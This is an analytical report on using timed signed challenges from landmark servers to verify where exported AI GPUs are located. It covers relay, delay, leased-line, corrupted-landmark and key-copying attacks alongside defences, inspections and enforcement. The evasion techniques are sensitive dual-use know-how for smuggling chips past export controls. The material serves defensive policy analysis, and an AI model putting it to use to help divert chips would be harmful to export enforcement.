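| Mafia fraud | External distance fraud | A computer near the landmark forwards the challenge to a distant chip | Time the signed answer |
| Distance fraud | Lone distance fraud | The chip answers before the challenge arrives, or signs faster than the checker assumed | Use a random challenge and deduct no unproven signing time |
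| Terrorist fraud | Assisted distance fraud | A computer near the landmark gives the timed reply, with help from a dishonest distant server | Require a timed reply that only the chip can compute |
| None | Distance hijacking | An honest chip near the landmark gives the timed reply, and a distant one claims it | Tie the timed reply to one chip's identity |

Many card protocols discourage terrorist fraud by ensuring that a prover cannot help an accomplice without also giving away his long-term key, which the accomplice could later use to impersonate him. This would not deter a data-center operator, because the accomplice is his own computer and he would willingly put the device key on it. The location check is therefore safe only if the operator cannot read the key.

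Distance hijacking matters for any design that keeps the slow signature out of the timed step. An operator might have one lawful GPU in Kuala Lumpur and hundreds in Shenzhen, and try to pass off the first GPU's timed replies as coming from the others. Cremers and colleagues found hijacking attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined, including Brands and Chaum's signature-based protocol from 1993. If the chip includes its identity in the commitment it sends before the timing starts, no other chip can claim its replies, and the protocol needs no extra messages. GPU firmware that signs only records of its own exchanges should also block the attack, but a designer adapting Brands and Chaum's protocol for GPUs would be unwise to rely on that alone.

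### Added delay

An operator can easily delay a chip's reply by holding it at the host or sending it over a longer route. This cannot make a chip falsely pass a test that requires a fast reply. An owner who delays replies from a lawfully placed chip only attracts an investigation.

Added delay is much more useful against a system that gives a best guess of the chip's location. Suppose a chip is on the straight line between two landmarks 1,000 km apart, 300 km from the first and 700 km from the second, and perfect fibers connect all three. The two discs then touch only at the chip. If the operator adds 4 ms to every answer to the first landmark, that landmark's fiber-speed bound grows from 300 to 700 km. The discs now overlap along 400 km of the line, and a system that picks the center places the chip 200 km from its true position, which is still in the overlap but at its edge.

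A strict bound still holds when delay is added, because every disc gets larger and still contains the chip. Avoine and colleagues cite a related result by Čapkun and Hubaux about landmarks that form a triangle. A device outside the triangle cannot prove that it is inside without shortening its measured distance to at least one landmark. A checker who wants to confirm that a chip is inside a country should therefore place landmarks on all sides of the site where possible.

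Best-guess position estimates have no such protection. IAPS cites experiments in which added delay moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and smaller shifts were harder to notice. Records of the path that messages take through the network do not reliably solve this. Gill, Ganjali and colleagues (2010) found that methods using such records did worse against an opponent because they gave the opponent more inputs to manipulate. The later IAPS design proposes path records as a second check on suspicious readings. They may help an investigator decide where to look, but they should not be used to justify accepting an answer that arrived too late.

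Delay can also help an opponent if the checker tests only whether a chip could be at its registered location. In an IAPS example, a Russian company registers a chip in Gdansk and runs it in nearby Kaliningrad. By slowing the chip's responses a little, the company can make sure that the estimated area includes both cities, so the chip passes. It may not need to slow them at all, because an ordinary connection is rarely good enough to tell the two apart. IAPS notes that Gondree and Peterson, who designed a scheme for checking where cloud companies keep data, were not concerned about this because they only wanted to confirm that the stated location was possible. An export-control check has to fail any chip that could be in Russia.

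The same applies to a rule that flags chips only when they seem to be in China. The smuggler can't delay a chip's responses after selling it, but the buyer in Shenzhen runs the server and can add delay until the estimated location falls in Vietnam or the sea.

Greater distances are harder to disguise. IAPS gives the example of chips that are registered in Canada but run in South Africa. If the operator slowed every answer until the possible area for the chips covered both countries, it would include most of the world. AI Frontiers suggests that an area this large would be a warning sign of tampering. The operator could instead try to delay the answers to each landmark by a different amount, but would need to know where the landmarks are and keep the false position consistent. IAPS considers this feasible mainly for states.

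A large estimated area is weak evidence of tampering by itself, because a bad connection also produces one. The evidence is stronger if the same site used to answer quickly or if other machines in the building still do. IAPS recommends a central registry of where each chip should be, as do Avellar and Grunewald. With a registry, an opponent who wants to exploit an imprecise estimate has to obtain chips registered close to where he plans to run them. This would be an obstacle for a buyer whose supplier is in Malaysia, but less of one for a buyer whose supplier is in Vietnam, just across the Chinese border.

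### Faster lines

Companies can lease dark fiber, which is installed but unused cable, and run it with their own equipment. Signals on it avoid queues and many of the internet's detours, though they travel no faster than in other fiber. IAPS estimated the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. At the same rates, a line the length of the direct route from Shenzhen to Singapore would cost roughly $160,000 to $2.4 million a month, although undersea cable is priced differently. A smuggler would not pay this, but an operator with 10,000 diverted GPUs, worth $400 million at an illustrative $40,000 each, easily could. One line would serve all the GPUs because the challenges carry so little data. IAPS adds that many likely opponents already lease such lines.

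Most of the published location schemes that IAPS surveyed rest on the assumption that nobody would use a leased line to reduce delay, and none includes a calculation of how much that would help. Against a plain distance bound, a leased line can only reduce the delay to the minimum for fiber. That wouldn't let a chip in Shenzhen pass as being in Singapore, because even the limit calculated at fiber speed allows only 19.8 ms, and a perfect cable from Shenzhen would need 26 ms.

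A leased line can, however, defeat any limit based on usual delays, including the fitted curves that best-guess systems use. IAPS expects that shorter delays would tend to pull the estimated position toward the area with the most landmarks and increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines can make a chip appear to be in a different place. Their warning is fair for estimates, but a chip that passes a fiber-speed limit over leased fiber is within the stated distance.

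To break a fiber-speed bound, an opponent needs a signal faster than light in glass. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a protocol that measures distance by sound, which an attacker could defeat by relaying the messages over radio. The speed difference is much smaller for AI chips but still matters. Microwave links and hollow-core fiber, which guides light through a hollow channel, come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip could be about 50% farther away than the checker believes. A round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore at full vacuum speed would take 17.3 ms, which is within the fiber-speed limit and leaves 2.5 ms for signing and everything else.

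Such a line would be very hard to build. Microwave relays must be within sight of one another, which is impractical across the South China Sea, and hollow-core fiber would require a new undersea cable. Satellite links lose much of their speed advantage because the signal has to travel up and back down. A signal relayed by a single satellite 550 km above the midpoint would need at least 19.5 ms for the round trip, leaving almost no time for the signature. IAPS also points out that switching between fiber and radio or laser links adds delay.

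Relays across land borders are a more realistic concern. A state, or a well-funded operator with permission on both sides, could build a chain of microwave towers over the short distance from the Chinese border to Hanoi. The signal's round trip would take about 0.9 ms, which is within the city's fiber-speed limit of 1.4 ms.

A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum stops all these attacks but causes more false alarms for honest owners. If signing and the network together take 8 ms, the result is the same under the vacuum-speed and fiber-speed limits in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Taipei and Hanoi. In Tokyo, the answer would pass the fiber-speed limit of 10.8 ms but fail the vacuum-speed limit of 7.2 ms.

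A proven minimum signing time would prevent this false alarm. If the minimum were 3.6 ms, the landmark in Tokyo could accept answers for up to 10.8 ms and still rule out every place in China, even over a vacuum-speed link. Without that proof, the checker has to decide whether anyone would build a fast line more than 1,000 km long to defeat the check. Smugglers wouldn't, so the fiber-speed limit would be good enough against them.

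### Corrupted landmarks and controlled routes

A corrupted landmark can let a distant chip pass even under the vacuum-speed limit. If the Singapore landmark reports 8 ms for an answer that took 27 ms, the chip in Shenzhen passes. An opponent might break into the landmark's software, bribe its staff, slow its clock or move the machine. A hacker working for a data-center operator could attempt the software break-in, but a state can do any of these to a machine on its own territory.

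Some ways of tampering with a landmark are easy to detect. A landmark times both the sending of its message and the arrival of the reply, so its clock only has to run at the right speed, and ordinary clock errors make no practical difference. To turn 27 ms into 13 ms, the clock would have to run at less than half speed, which anyone comparing it with another clock would notice. If someone moves a landmark far from its recorded position, other landmarks can detect the move by timing its signed replies. Software that falsifies the records for a few chosen chips is harder to find, because everything else about the landmark looks normal.

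The later IAPS design would run the landmark's software in a secure enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The enclave would attest to what it is running, which would expose altered software, but it would also need a clock that the owner cannot slow down.

Another defense is to assume that some landmarks are corrupted. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which an opponent who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. In Sheng and colleagues' system, the checker first decides what share of corrupted landmarks to tolerate. With ten landmarks and a tolerance of 30%, the system accepts any location that at least seven of the ten discs cover, so two corrupted landmarks cannot move the result away from the true position. This tolerance makes the accepted area larger. In a trial with 450 landmarks, the system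 could show that about 45% of honest machines were within 100 km of their claimed position and about 95% within 1,000 km.

A radius of 1,000 km would be small enough to clear a chip in Kuala Lumpur, barely small enough for one in Tokyo and too large for one in Hanoi. These figures also rest on assumptions that fit a state opponent poorly. Sheng and colleagues assume that the corrupted landmarks are scattered at random, but a state would take over the ones it could reach. They also assume that every honest landmark's disc contains the machine, although they draw the discs from delays on ordinary connections. A fast private line from Shenzhen to Singapore could therefore make several honest landmarks' discs too small at once, and a vote among them would not reveal the error.

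The system's method of cleaning its calibration data adds to this problem. To remove false reports from corrupted landmarks, it discards the measurements with the greatest distance for their delay. Some of these are honest measurements of unusually fast connections, which a checker needs to know about. Sheng and colleagues compensate with a correction factor, 1.2 in their example, but a bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum avoids the problem because it needs no calibration.

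The same idea gives a simpler rule for clearing chips. If the checker allows for one corrupted landmark, two landmarks must each receive a signed answer fast enough to rule out China. At least one of them is honest, and its measurement is enough. Allowing for two corrupted landmarks requires three fast answers. Different organizations should run the landmarks, in different buildings, so that one break-in or bribe does not compromise them all. IAPS estimates that each server costs $25,000 a year, so a second landmark in every major data-center city would be cheap. IAPS favors placing many landmarks near the chips for similar reasons, but warns that each additional machine is another target.

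A state that controls only the cables and internet providers around a landmark has much less power than one that controls the landmark itself. It can block, delay or reroute challenges, but none of this makes an answer from Shenzhen arrive sooner. It can also cause false alarms, and a government that wanted to discredit the system might slow the traffic of honest data centers until many of their chips failed the location check.

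An attacker could also flood the landmarks with traffic so that no chip could reach them. According to the later IAPS design, most such attacks would probably last only hours, so repeating the check would usually be enough. But a state could slow one data center's traffic for months, and the delay measured at the landmark would look the same as one caused by a permanent detour in the cable. BIS might then send an inspector to a site where every chip was where it should be.

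## Hardware tampering and copied keys

The defenses against relays all assume that only the chip can produce its signature. Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur copies a GPU's device key onto an ordinary computer, leaves the computer at the registered site and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. A landmark across town sends a challenge, the computer signs it, and the answer arrives within 2 ms. Nothing travels to Shenzhen and back, so there is no extra delay. The distance bound is still correct, but it now applies to the computer instead of the GPU. As IAPS acknowledged in 2024, the scheme works only if the chip can keep its key secret from an adversary.

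Checking the firmware would not expose the copy, because anyone who holds the device key could certify a new attestation key and sign a report with whatever measurements Nvidia expects. More landmarks would not help either, because the computer is where the GPU should be. The computer might answer sooner than the GPU did, which would produce a smaller distance bound. A checker who knew the GPU's minimum signing time might suspect an answer that came too quickly, but the operator could add a little delay.

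Copying a chip's key takes effort only once. A small computer holding the copied keys could then answer landmarks on behalf of thousands of GPUs, which would never need to contact a landmark again. A relay, by contrast, needs a fast line for as long as the deception lasts, and its signals still cannot travel faster than light.

### Why extra landmarks cannot replace the key

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that, under the usual assumptions, a location check cannot do without keys and rely on position alone. In the paper's setting, several verifiers at known places try to confirm that a device is at a claimed position between them. Messages travel at the speed of light, and the verifiers can coordinate in secret, but the device has no secret of its own. Cheaters may place identical devices at several points and exchange messages among them without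 the verifiers noticing.

An example with two landmarks shows why every possible protocol fails. The landmarks are 1,200 km apart, one in the west and one in the east, and a device claims to be at the midpoint. Both landmarks send a challenge at 0 ms. At 300 km per ms, the challenges would reach an honest device at 2 ms, and its reply would reach both landmarks at 4 ms.

A cheater leaves the midpoint empty and puts one machine 300 km west of it and another 300 km east. Each machine receives the challenge from its nearer landmark after 1 ms and forwards it to the other machine, 600 km away, where it arrives 3 ms after the landmark sent it. Both machines now have both challenges and can work out the honest device's reply. Each sends that reply to its nearer landmark 1 ms later than the honest device would have, but the reply has 300 km less to travel, so it arrives after exactly 4 ms, just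 as the honest device's would.

A third landmark would only require the cheater to add a third machine. In the general proof, the cheater places a machine on the line between each landmark and the claimed position, all at the same distance from that position, and the machines wait until each has every message. Encryption that the cheater cannot break does not prevent this, because the machines only compute what an honest device at the claimed position would compute.

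A key that nobody can copy defeats this attack. Suppose the reply requires a key that exists only in a chip at the western machine. The challenge from the eastern landmark has to travel 900 km to the chip and the signature 900 km back, which takes 6 ms. The eastern landmark rejects the answer because it was due after 4 ms. Chandran and colleagues mention this solution, in which the verifiers give each future user tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone, but they set it aside because they wanted to know what position alone could prove. An AI chip with a protected key is an attempt to build such hardware, so location checks could still work despite their theorem. The theorem does rule out compensating for weak keys with more landmarks or a cleverer exchange of messages.

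They also found a way to check position without keys, provided cheaters can store only a limited amount of data. In its simplest form, one landmark broadcasts a stream of random data too large to store, and another sends a short number timed to meet the stream at the claimed position. A machine there can use the number to compute an answer from the stream as it passes. A machine closer to the first landmark sees the stream before it knows the number, so it cannot compute the answer. A machine farther from the first landmark than the claimed position cannot get an answer back in time.

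This would work poorly for AI chips. A data center can store anything its network connection can deliver, and internet messages do not arrive at such precise times. The test would also show only that some machine was at the registered address, which could be a cheap computer rather than the AI chip.

### How well current hardware protects its keys

The vendors' own documents and recent research both suggest that attestation, which chip makers designed mainly to protect customers who rent servers, offers less protection against someone who owns the hardware and has plenty of time:

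- Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list basic physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing addresses, but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.
- SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to servers had defeated the protections of current Intel and AMD processors in a 2025 project called TEE.fail, and had broken Nvidia's GPU attestation as a result.
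- Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type remained outside the scope of its protections, and AMD took the same position.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that many AI chips can already sign messages, but calls their resistance to an adversary "unclear" and warns that new chips could be needed.
- Ansari concluded in 2026 that attestation on AI chips still required research and development before regulators could depend on it.
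- Tee and Happel argued in 2026 that an adversary with laboratory equipment could potentially extract the keys from Nvidia GPUs, but they did not try it.

TEE.fail is the most concrete of these findings, but it does not show that anyone has copied a GPU's device key. The paper attributes the effect on GPUs to the CPU's confidential virtual machine, on which Nvidia's confidential computing relies. A landmark that times and checks the GPU's own signature does not need to trust that virtual machine. The result is much more damaging to any design in which the CPU holds the secret for the timed reply, including the stopgap of running Brands and Chaum's quick exchange in a confidential virtual machine.

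Calling the vendors' position negligent would be unfair, because a cloud customer may reasonably expect the provider to restrict entry and vet technicians. Nertney and Mandakolathur list both among the usual measures for securing a data center. In a location check, however, the person who controls entry and employs the technicians may be the one trying to copy the key.

### A flaw in every chip or work on each one

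Each chip has its own key, so an opponent who needs laboratory work to copy a key has to repeat that work on every chip he wants to hide. But a flaw in the design or firmware could expose the keys of a whole generation of chips. A theft from the manufacturer could do the same if the company kept copies of the keys, and so could a backdoor, which Ansari fears a state could insert during manufacturing.

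These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate how costs change with the number of chips. Suppose a laboratory costs $2 million to set up, and each key it copies costs another $20,000. Suppose also that finding a flaw that affects every chip costs $10 million, after which copying each key costs $10.

| Hypothetical cost | 100 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on each chip, total | $4 million | about $2 billion |
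| Laboratory work on each chip, per chip | $40,000 | about $20,000 |
| One flaw in every chip, total | about $10 million | $11 million |
| One flaw in every chip, per chip | about $100,000 | $110 |

At an illustrative price of $40,000 per GPU, neither approach makes sense for 100 chips, because copying the keys would cost at least as much as the chips. For 100,000 chips, laboratory work would raise the cost of each chip by half, while exploiting a flaw shared by every chip would add almost nothing. With these numbers, finding a flaw becomes cheaper than laboratory work at about 400 chips, if such a flaw exists.

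Copying keys in a laboratory also takes time and may ruin some chips. A laboratory that copied ten keys a day would finish 100 chips in ten days but need 27 years for 100,000. If it destroyed one chip in ten, each surviving chip would cost about $22,200 instead of $20,000, not counting the cost of the laboratory.

Nobody has published real figures for these costs on an H100 or a Blackwell GPU, and the conclusion depends on them. If copying a key cost $500 instead of $20,000, having to repeat the work on each chip would deter few large buyers. Still, an expensive attack that must be repeated on each chip is a much smaller problem for a checker than a cheap one that works on all of them. A small reseller is unlikely to attempt either, but a state that wants 100,000 chips has a strong reason to look for a flaw they all share.

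### Generating keys on the chip and revoking them

One way to prevent a mass theft of keys is to have each chip generate its own. The secret key never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer records only the matching public key, so there is no list of secret keys for a thief to steal or an employee to sell. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a key fused onto the GPU, but do not say whether the chip generates it or the factory's equipment writes it. It would be useful for Nvidia to publish this. Generating the key on the chip does not protect it from someone who later opens the chip, or from a state that has tampered with the chip's random number generator.

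If a key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. IAPS describes a similar practice for stolen phones, in which mobile networks refuse to register any phone whose identification number is on a blocklist. A stolen phone is of little use without a network, but an AI chip can train models without ever contacting a landmark. Revoking the certificate only makes the chip fail the location check. That may not matter to the chip's holder in Shenzhen, but the registered owner in Malaysia would have to explain the failure.

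The manufacturer also has to know which keys to revoke, and a copied key looks normal in the records because the chip seems to be at its registered site and to answer every challenge on time. Two simultaneous answers from distant places would reveal a copy, but the operator has no reason to connect the diverted chip to a landmark, so inspectors are more likely to discover the copying.

Revocation works worst after a flaw has exposed many keys. A firmware update might fix the flaw, but nobody can replace the device keys already fused into the chips. The checker would not know which keys an opponent had copied before the update, so it would have to either leave the copies valid or revoke every key in that chip generation, which would make honest owners' chips fail the check too.

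### Enclosures and inspections

A sealed enclosure could make the chip harder to reach. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says the company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that are meant to prevent even nanometer-scale changes to a chip. The post gives no test results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still lists tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among the proposed solutions.

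It is easier to detect that someone has opened an enclosure than to prevent it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips, among which it includes seals, special packaging and video surveillance, as highly feasible within one to five years. The same report lists tamper-proof enclosures as one of the main difficulties in building more ambitious verification hardware. A seal deters no one unless inspectors check it, and the report notes that tamper evidence only helps to find violators and must be combined with enforcement.

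An enclosure could instead detect an intrusion and erase the key. The chip would then fail its location checks, alerting the checker without an in-person inspection. But the detector would need power while the chip was in transit, and a false alarm would make an honest owner's chip appear missing. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) studies how to protect a whole computer by monitoring radio signals for signs of tampering. Moving fans complicate this, and many AI servers have a lot of them. Enclosures would also do little for the many chips already abroad, since a seal added now cannot show whether someone has already copied the key.

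Spot inspections do not depend on how skilled the opponent's laboratory is. If an operator has removed 10% of the GPUs at a site, an inspector who examines 29 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has removed 1%, the inspector needs to examine about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes are nearly the same for a site with 10,000 GPUs as for one with 100,000. The inspector has to choose the sample on arrival, before the operator can borrow GPUs from another site.

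Asking each GPU to sign a message would no longer be enough, because a dummy server with a copied key could sign it too. The inspector would also have to look at the hardware or give it a calculation that only a real GPU could finish in time.

Inspections and location checks work better together if the chips have good seals. Suppose an inspector visits a site in January and again in July, and finds the same chip with an unbroken seal both times. Unless someone forged the seal or exploited a flaw that doesn't require opening the chip, the key stayed only in that chip, so the signed answers between the two visits came from it. The July visit confirms six months of location checks. Without the seal, the two visits would show only that the chip was there on those days.

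Other proposals rely much more on controlling the building. A talk by Aarne, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending attestation to an entire data center and combining it with verifiable access control and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites, and does not rely on seals, signing keys or hardware fingerprints as the only defense. These measures would make copying keys much harder. But if trusted guards watch every chip in a building, timing from a landmark adds little to what the guards already know about where the chips are. Timing is most useful at the many sites where such guards are too expensive.

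### Identifying a GPU without a key

Tee and Happel propose avoiding stored keys. Their program turns a GPU's small manufacturing differences into a fingerprint, a long series of numbers that is similar each time the program runs on the same GPU but different on another. An opponent would then have no stored key to extract and would have to imitate the behavior of the whole chip.

The check has two phases. Before a GPU is sold, the manufacturer runs the program with many starting numbers, called seeds, and records the fingerprint each one produces. After the sale, a landmark sends the GPU an unused seed from this record. The GPU runs the program and returns the fingerprint, and the landmark times the answer and compares it with the record. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The number of possible seeds must also be so large that the owner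 cannot compute all the answers before moving the chip.

The program makes the GPU's processing units compete to read and increase a shared counter. The numbers each unit reads show the order in which the units reached the counter, and this order differs slightly from one GPU to another. The program repeats this over many rounds, and the seed determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits.

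Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through the cloud service vast.ai. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as later checks. The computer then matched each check to the most similar record for the same seed. With a single run, it picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When it used the better match from two runs, it was right every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

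The "up to 100%" in their abstract refers to this second result, in which the program always identified which of 24 known GPUs had produced a pair of fingerprints. Every GPU in the test was already in the records, so there was always a correct match to find. A location check must also reject GPUs that are not in the records, which requires a rule for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would contain about 5 billion pairs of GPUs whose fingerprints might resemble each other, compared with 276 pairs in the test. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more fingerprints per GPU to stay as accurate.

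Tee and Happel also did not establish whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, changes in temperature or years of use. This matters because the manufacturer would record the fingerprints before sale and check them in another building, perhaps in a much hotter country. No one tried to imitate a GPU or speed up the program either. Tee and Happel acknowledge these gaps and suggest developing many different programs, so that an opponent who had defeated the known ones could still face a new one. They published their code and data, which should help others test their work. Happel works for TamperSec, so he has a commercial interest in whether regulators consider on-chip keys safe enough.

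A daily check for five years would use 1,825 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed at 2.9 seconds each, registering each GPU would take almost 12 hours of factory time. The records would also need protection, since a thief could look up the answers to challenges in them, much as he could use a stolen list of keys.

The running time is a more serious obstacle to checking location remotely. An owner who made the program run 1% faster than the checker assumed would gain 29 ms, more than the 26 ms fiber round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. A GPU in China could therefore answer the landmark at the expected time. Leaving the fingerprint out of the timed step would not solve this, because a proxy in Singapore could then send the timed reply.

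Alpay and Alpay also recognize a GPU by small timing differences, which they measure as it reads its memory. They chose this method partly because a customer renting a consumer Blackwell card cannot use Nvidia's confidential-computing attestation. Fingerprints could therefore help identify chips with no usable device key, as well as chips whose keys someone may have copied.

Fingerprinting looks more useful for on-site inspections than for remote checks by landmarks, at least until someone makes it much faster or proves a firm minimum for its running time. An inspector could disconnect a server from the network, run the fingerprinting program on its GPU and compare the result with the factory record. The three-second running time would not matter, because a disconnected server could not get the answer from a distant GPU. This would catch a dummy server that had passed every remote check with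 a copied key, provided that the fingerprint had not changed since it was recorded at the factory.

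## What location checks can do for export controls

Smugglers have relied on shell companies and false labels, and have not needed to copy keys or build relays, because hardly anyone has checked where chips are after a sale. Location checks would make smuggling harder, mainly by showing BIS which buyers to investigate, so their value depends heavily on how BIS follows up.

### Routes and scale

Smuggled chips usually pass through a third country where a buyer can import them lawfully. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments averaged about $270,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. Chinese universities and research institutes also obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, through uncredentialed companies and as part of much larger contracts.

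Other shipments are far bigger. Grunewald told Transformer that as many as 10,000 GPUs may go straight into a data center. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

The best recent estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of the chips were more powerful than an H100, so the median estimate for the number of actual chips is lower, at about 466,000. That is still more than four times the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia reports for Fleet Intelligence.

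Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's gray market by the likely sales per seller, and got about 700,000.

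Both methods depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips, with a total stock of perhaps 100,000 H100s, but called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger is the Super Micro case, in which the US Justice Department alleges that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a foreign company that could not have stored or used so many. Brokers allegedly sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifies $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price on Epoch AI's list, that is roughly 16,000 GPUs.

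The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company. Epoch AI quotes a news investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

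Big cases probably attract more investigators than small ones, so the list may make the trade look more concentrated than it is. A check that caught only the largest buyers could still matter a good deal.

### A wrong answer or no answer

Suppose a GPU registered in Kuala Lumpur ends up in Shenzhen, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends it a challenge every day. If the new owner leaves the software running, the chip's signed answer arrives too late and the chip fails the check. The late answer shows at least that the chip is running, and the IP address it came from may help an investigator.

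A late answer might expose a careless buyer, but a careful one would block the landmark's messages or never install the software. If he kept answering to protect his supplier, he would need a way to fake the location. Late answers should therefore become rarer as smugglers learn about the check, and most diverted chips will probably not answer at all.

Chips can also fail to respond for many innocent reasons. They may still be in transit or in a warehouse, and a new data center may wait months for its power connection. GPUs break down, operators keep spare servers switched off, and a changed firewall setting can block the landmark's challenges. Some customers keep their machines off the internet for security. A fault at the landmark can cut off responses from every chip in a city, though this at least is easy to recognize.

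One unresponsive chip therefore means very little. The checker learns more from how long chips stay unresponsive, how many of the same buyer's chips are affected, and whether they have ever responded. If a data center's GPUs have responded for a year and then 1% of them stop, the most likely cause is ordinary breakdowns. If a new company has bought 5,000 GPUs and none has responded three months after delivery, it may be a shell company or it may still be waiting for electricity, and an inspector could probably find out which in an afternoon.

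If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, most of the servers would never have responded to location checks from the buyer's country. The replica servers allegedly set out for inspectors could not have responded in their place. BIS could have had a strong reason to investigate within weeks of the first large delivery.

### Inquiry, inspection and refusal

When a chip does not respond to location checks, BIS or the seller should first ask the owner to reconnect it or explain within a few days why that is impossible. An honest owner can usually name the broken servers or show that the building has no power yet. Other records can help test the explanation. For example, an owner who claims that 5,000 GPUs are running behind a firewall should have electricity bills consistent with running that many. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports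 that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

If the owner's explanation isn't convincing, someone has to inspect the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay-based checks first and following up anomalies by video or in person. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, similarly concluded that the most robust and feasible system would combine ping-based checks with physical inspections, and that this combination would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warned that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

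The third step is to stop selling to the buyer. By the time a chip stops responding, it may already be in China, where BIS has little chance of recovering it, so the check mostly helps prevent further diversion. If sellers had to stop shipping to any buyer whose chips weren't verified in the buyer's country within 60 days of delivery, a new shell company could divert at most about two months' worth of chips. At the pace alleged in the Super Micro case, that would still be $510 million of servers. Limiting how many unverified chips a new buyer can hold would therefore be more useful than a deadline alone. With a limit of 500 GPUs, a smuggler would need more than 30 shell companies to obtain the roughly 16,000 allegedly diverted in those two months.

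Somebody other than the buyer has to notice when a chip does not answer, because a shell company will not report itself. CSET recommends that one organization keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict, because it loses a sale when it refuses a suspicious customer.

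A lead is of little use if the government is slow to act on it, as the Megaspeed case illustrates. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Epoch AI wrote about the missing GPUs in April 2026, but Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, until 23 November, a delay that more landmarks would not have shortened.

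### A worked example

The number of false alarms determines whether inspectors can keep up. Suppose BIS has to watch 1 million AI chips at 2,000 foreign sites, and the operators of 40 sites have diverted a large share of their chips. The system flags a site if many of its chips are silent or late for a month. In a year, it flags 36 of the 40 diverting sites and some share of the other 1,960. Ten inspectors visit 25 sites each, or 250 in total, and always recognize diversion.

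These assumptions are hypothetical. The number of inspectors, ten, matches the extra staff that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects BIS to need under the proposed law (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). But CBO expects those staff to write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so the inspectors would be in addition to them. At CBO's average of $240,000 per employee, the inspectors would cost $2.4 million a year, not including travel.

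| Honest sites flagged in a year | Total sites flagged | Diverting sites found in 250 visits | Visits needed if inquiries clear 80% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 134 | 36 | 56 |
| 20% | 428 | 21 | 114 |
| 50% | 1,016 | 9 | 232 |

Without a location check, 250 visits to randomly chosen sites would find about 5 of the 40. If the system wrongly flags half of the honest sites, close to IAPS's guess for the vacuum-speed rule, 250 random visits to flagged sites would find about 9. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, inspectors could visit every flagged site, finding 36 of the 40, and have 116 visits left over.

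The last column shows that if phone calls and documents clear four-fifths of the false alarms, inspectors can visit every remaining site even in the worst case. This assumes that no operator who has diverted chips is cleared the same way, which is optimistic because smugglers use forged papers. Many false alarms should also become rarer over time. If a building fails because its cable takes a permanent detour, one visit can confirm that the chips are there, and BIS can then move a landmark closer or use a different kind of check for that site.

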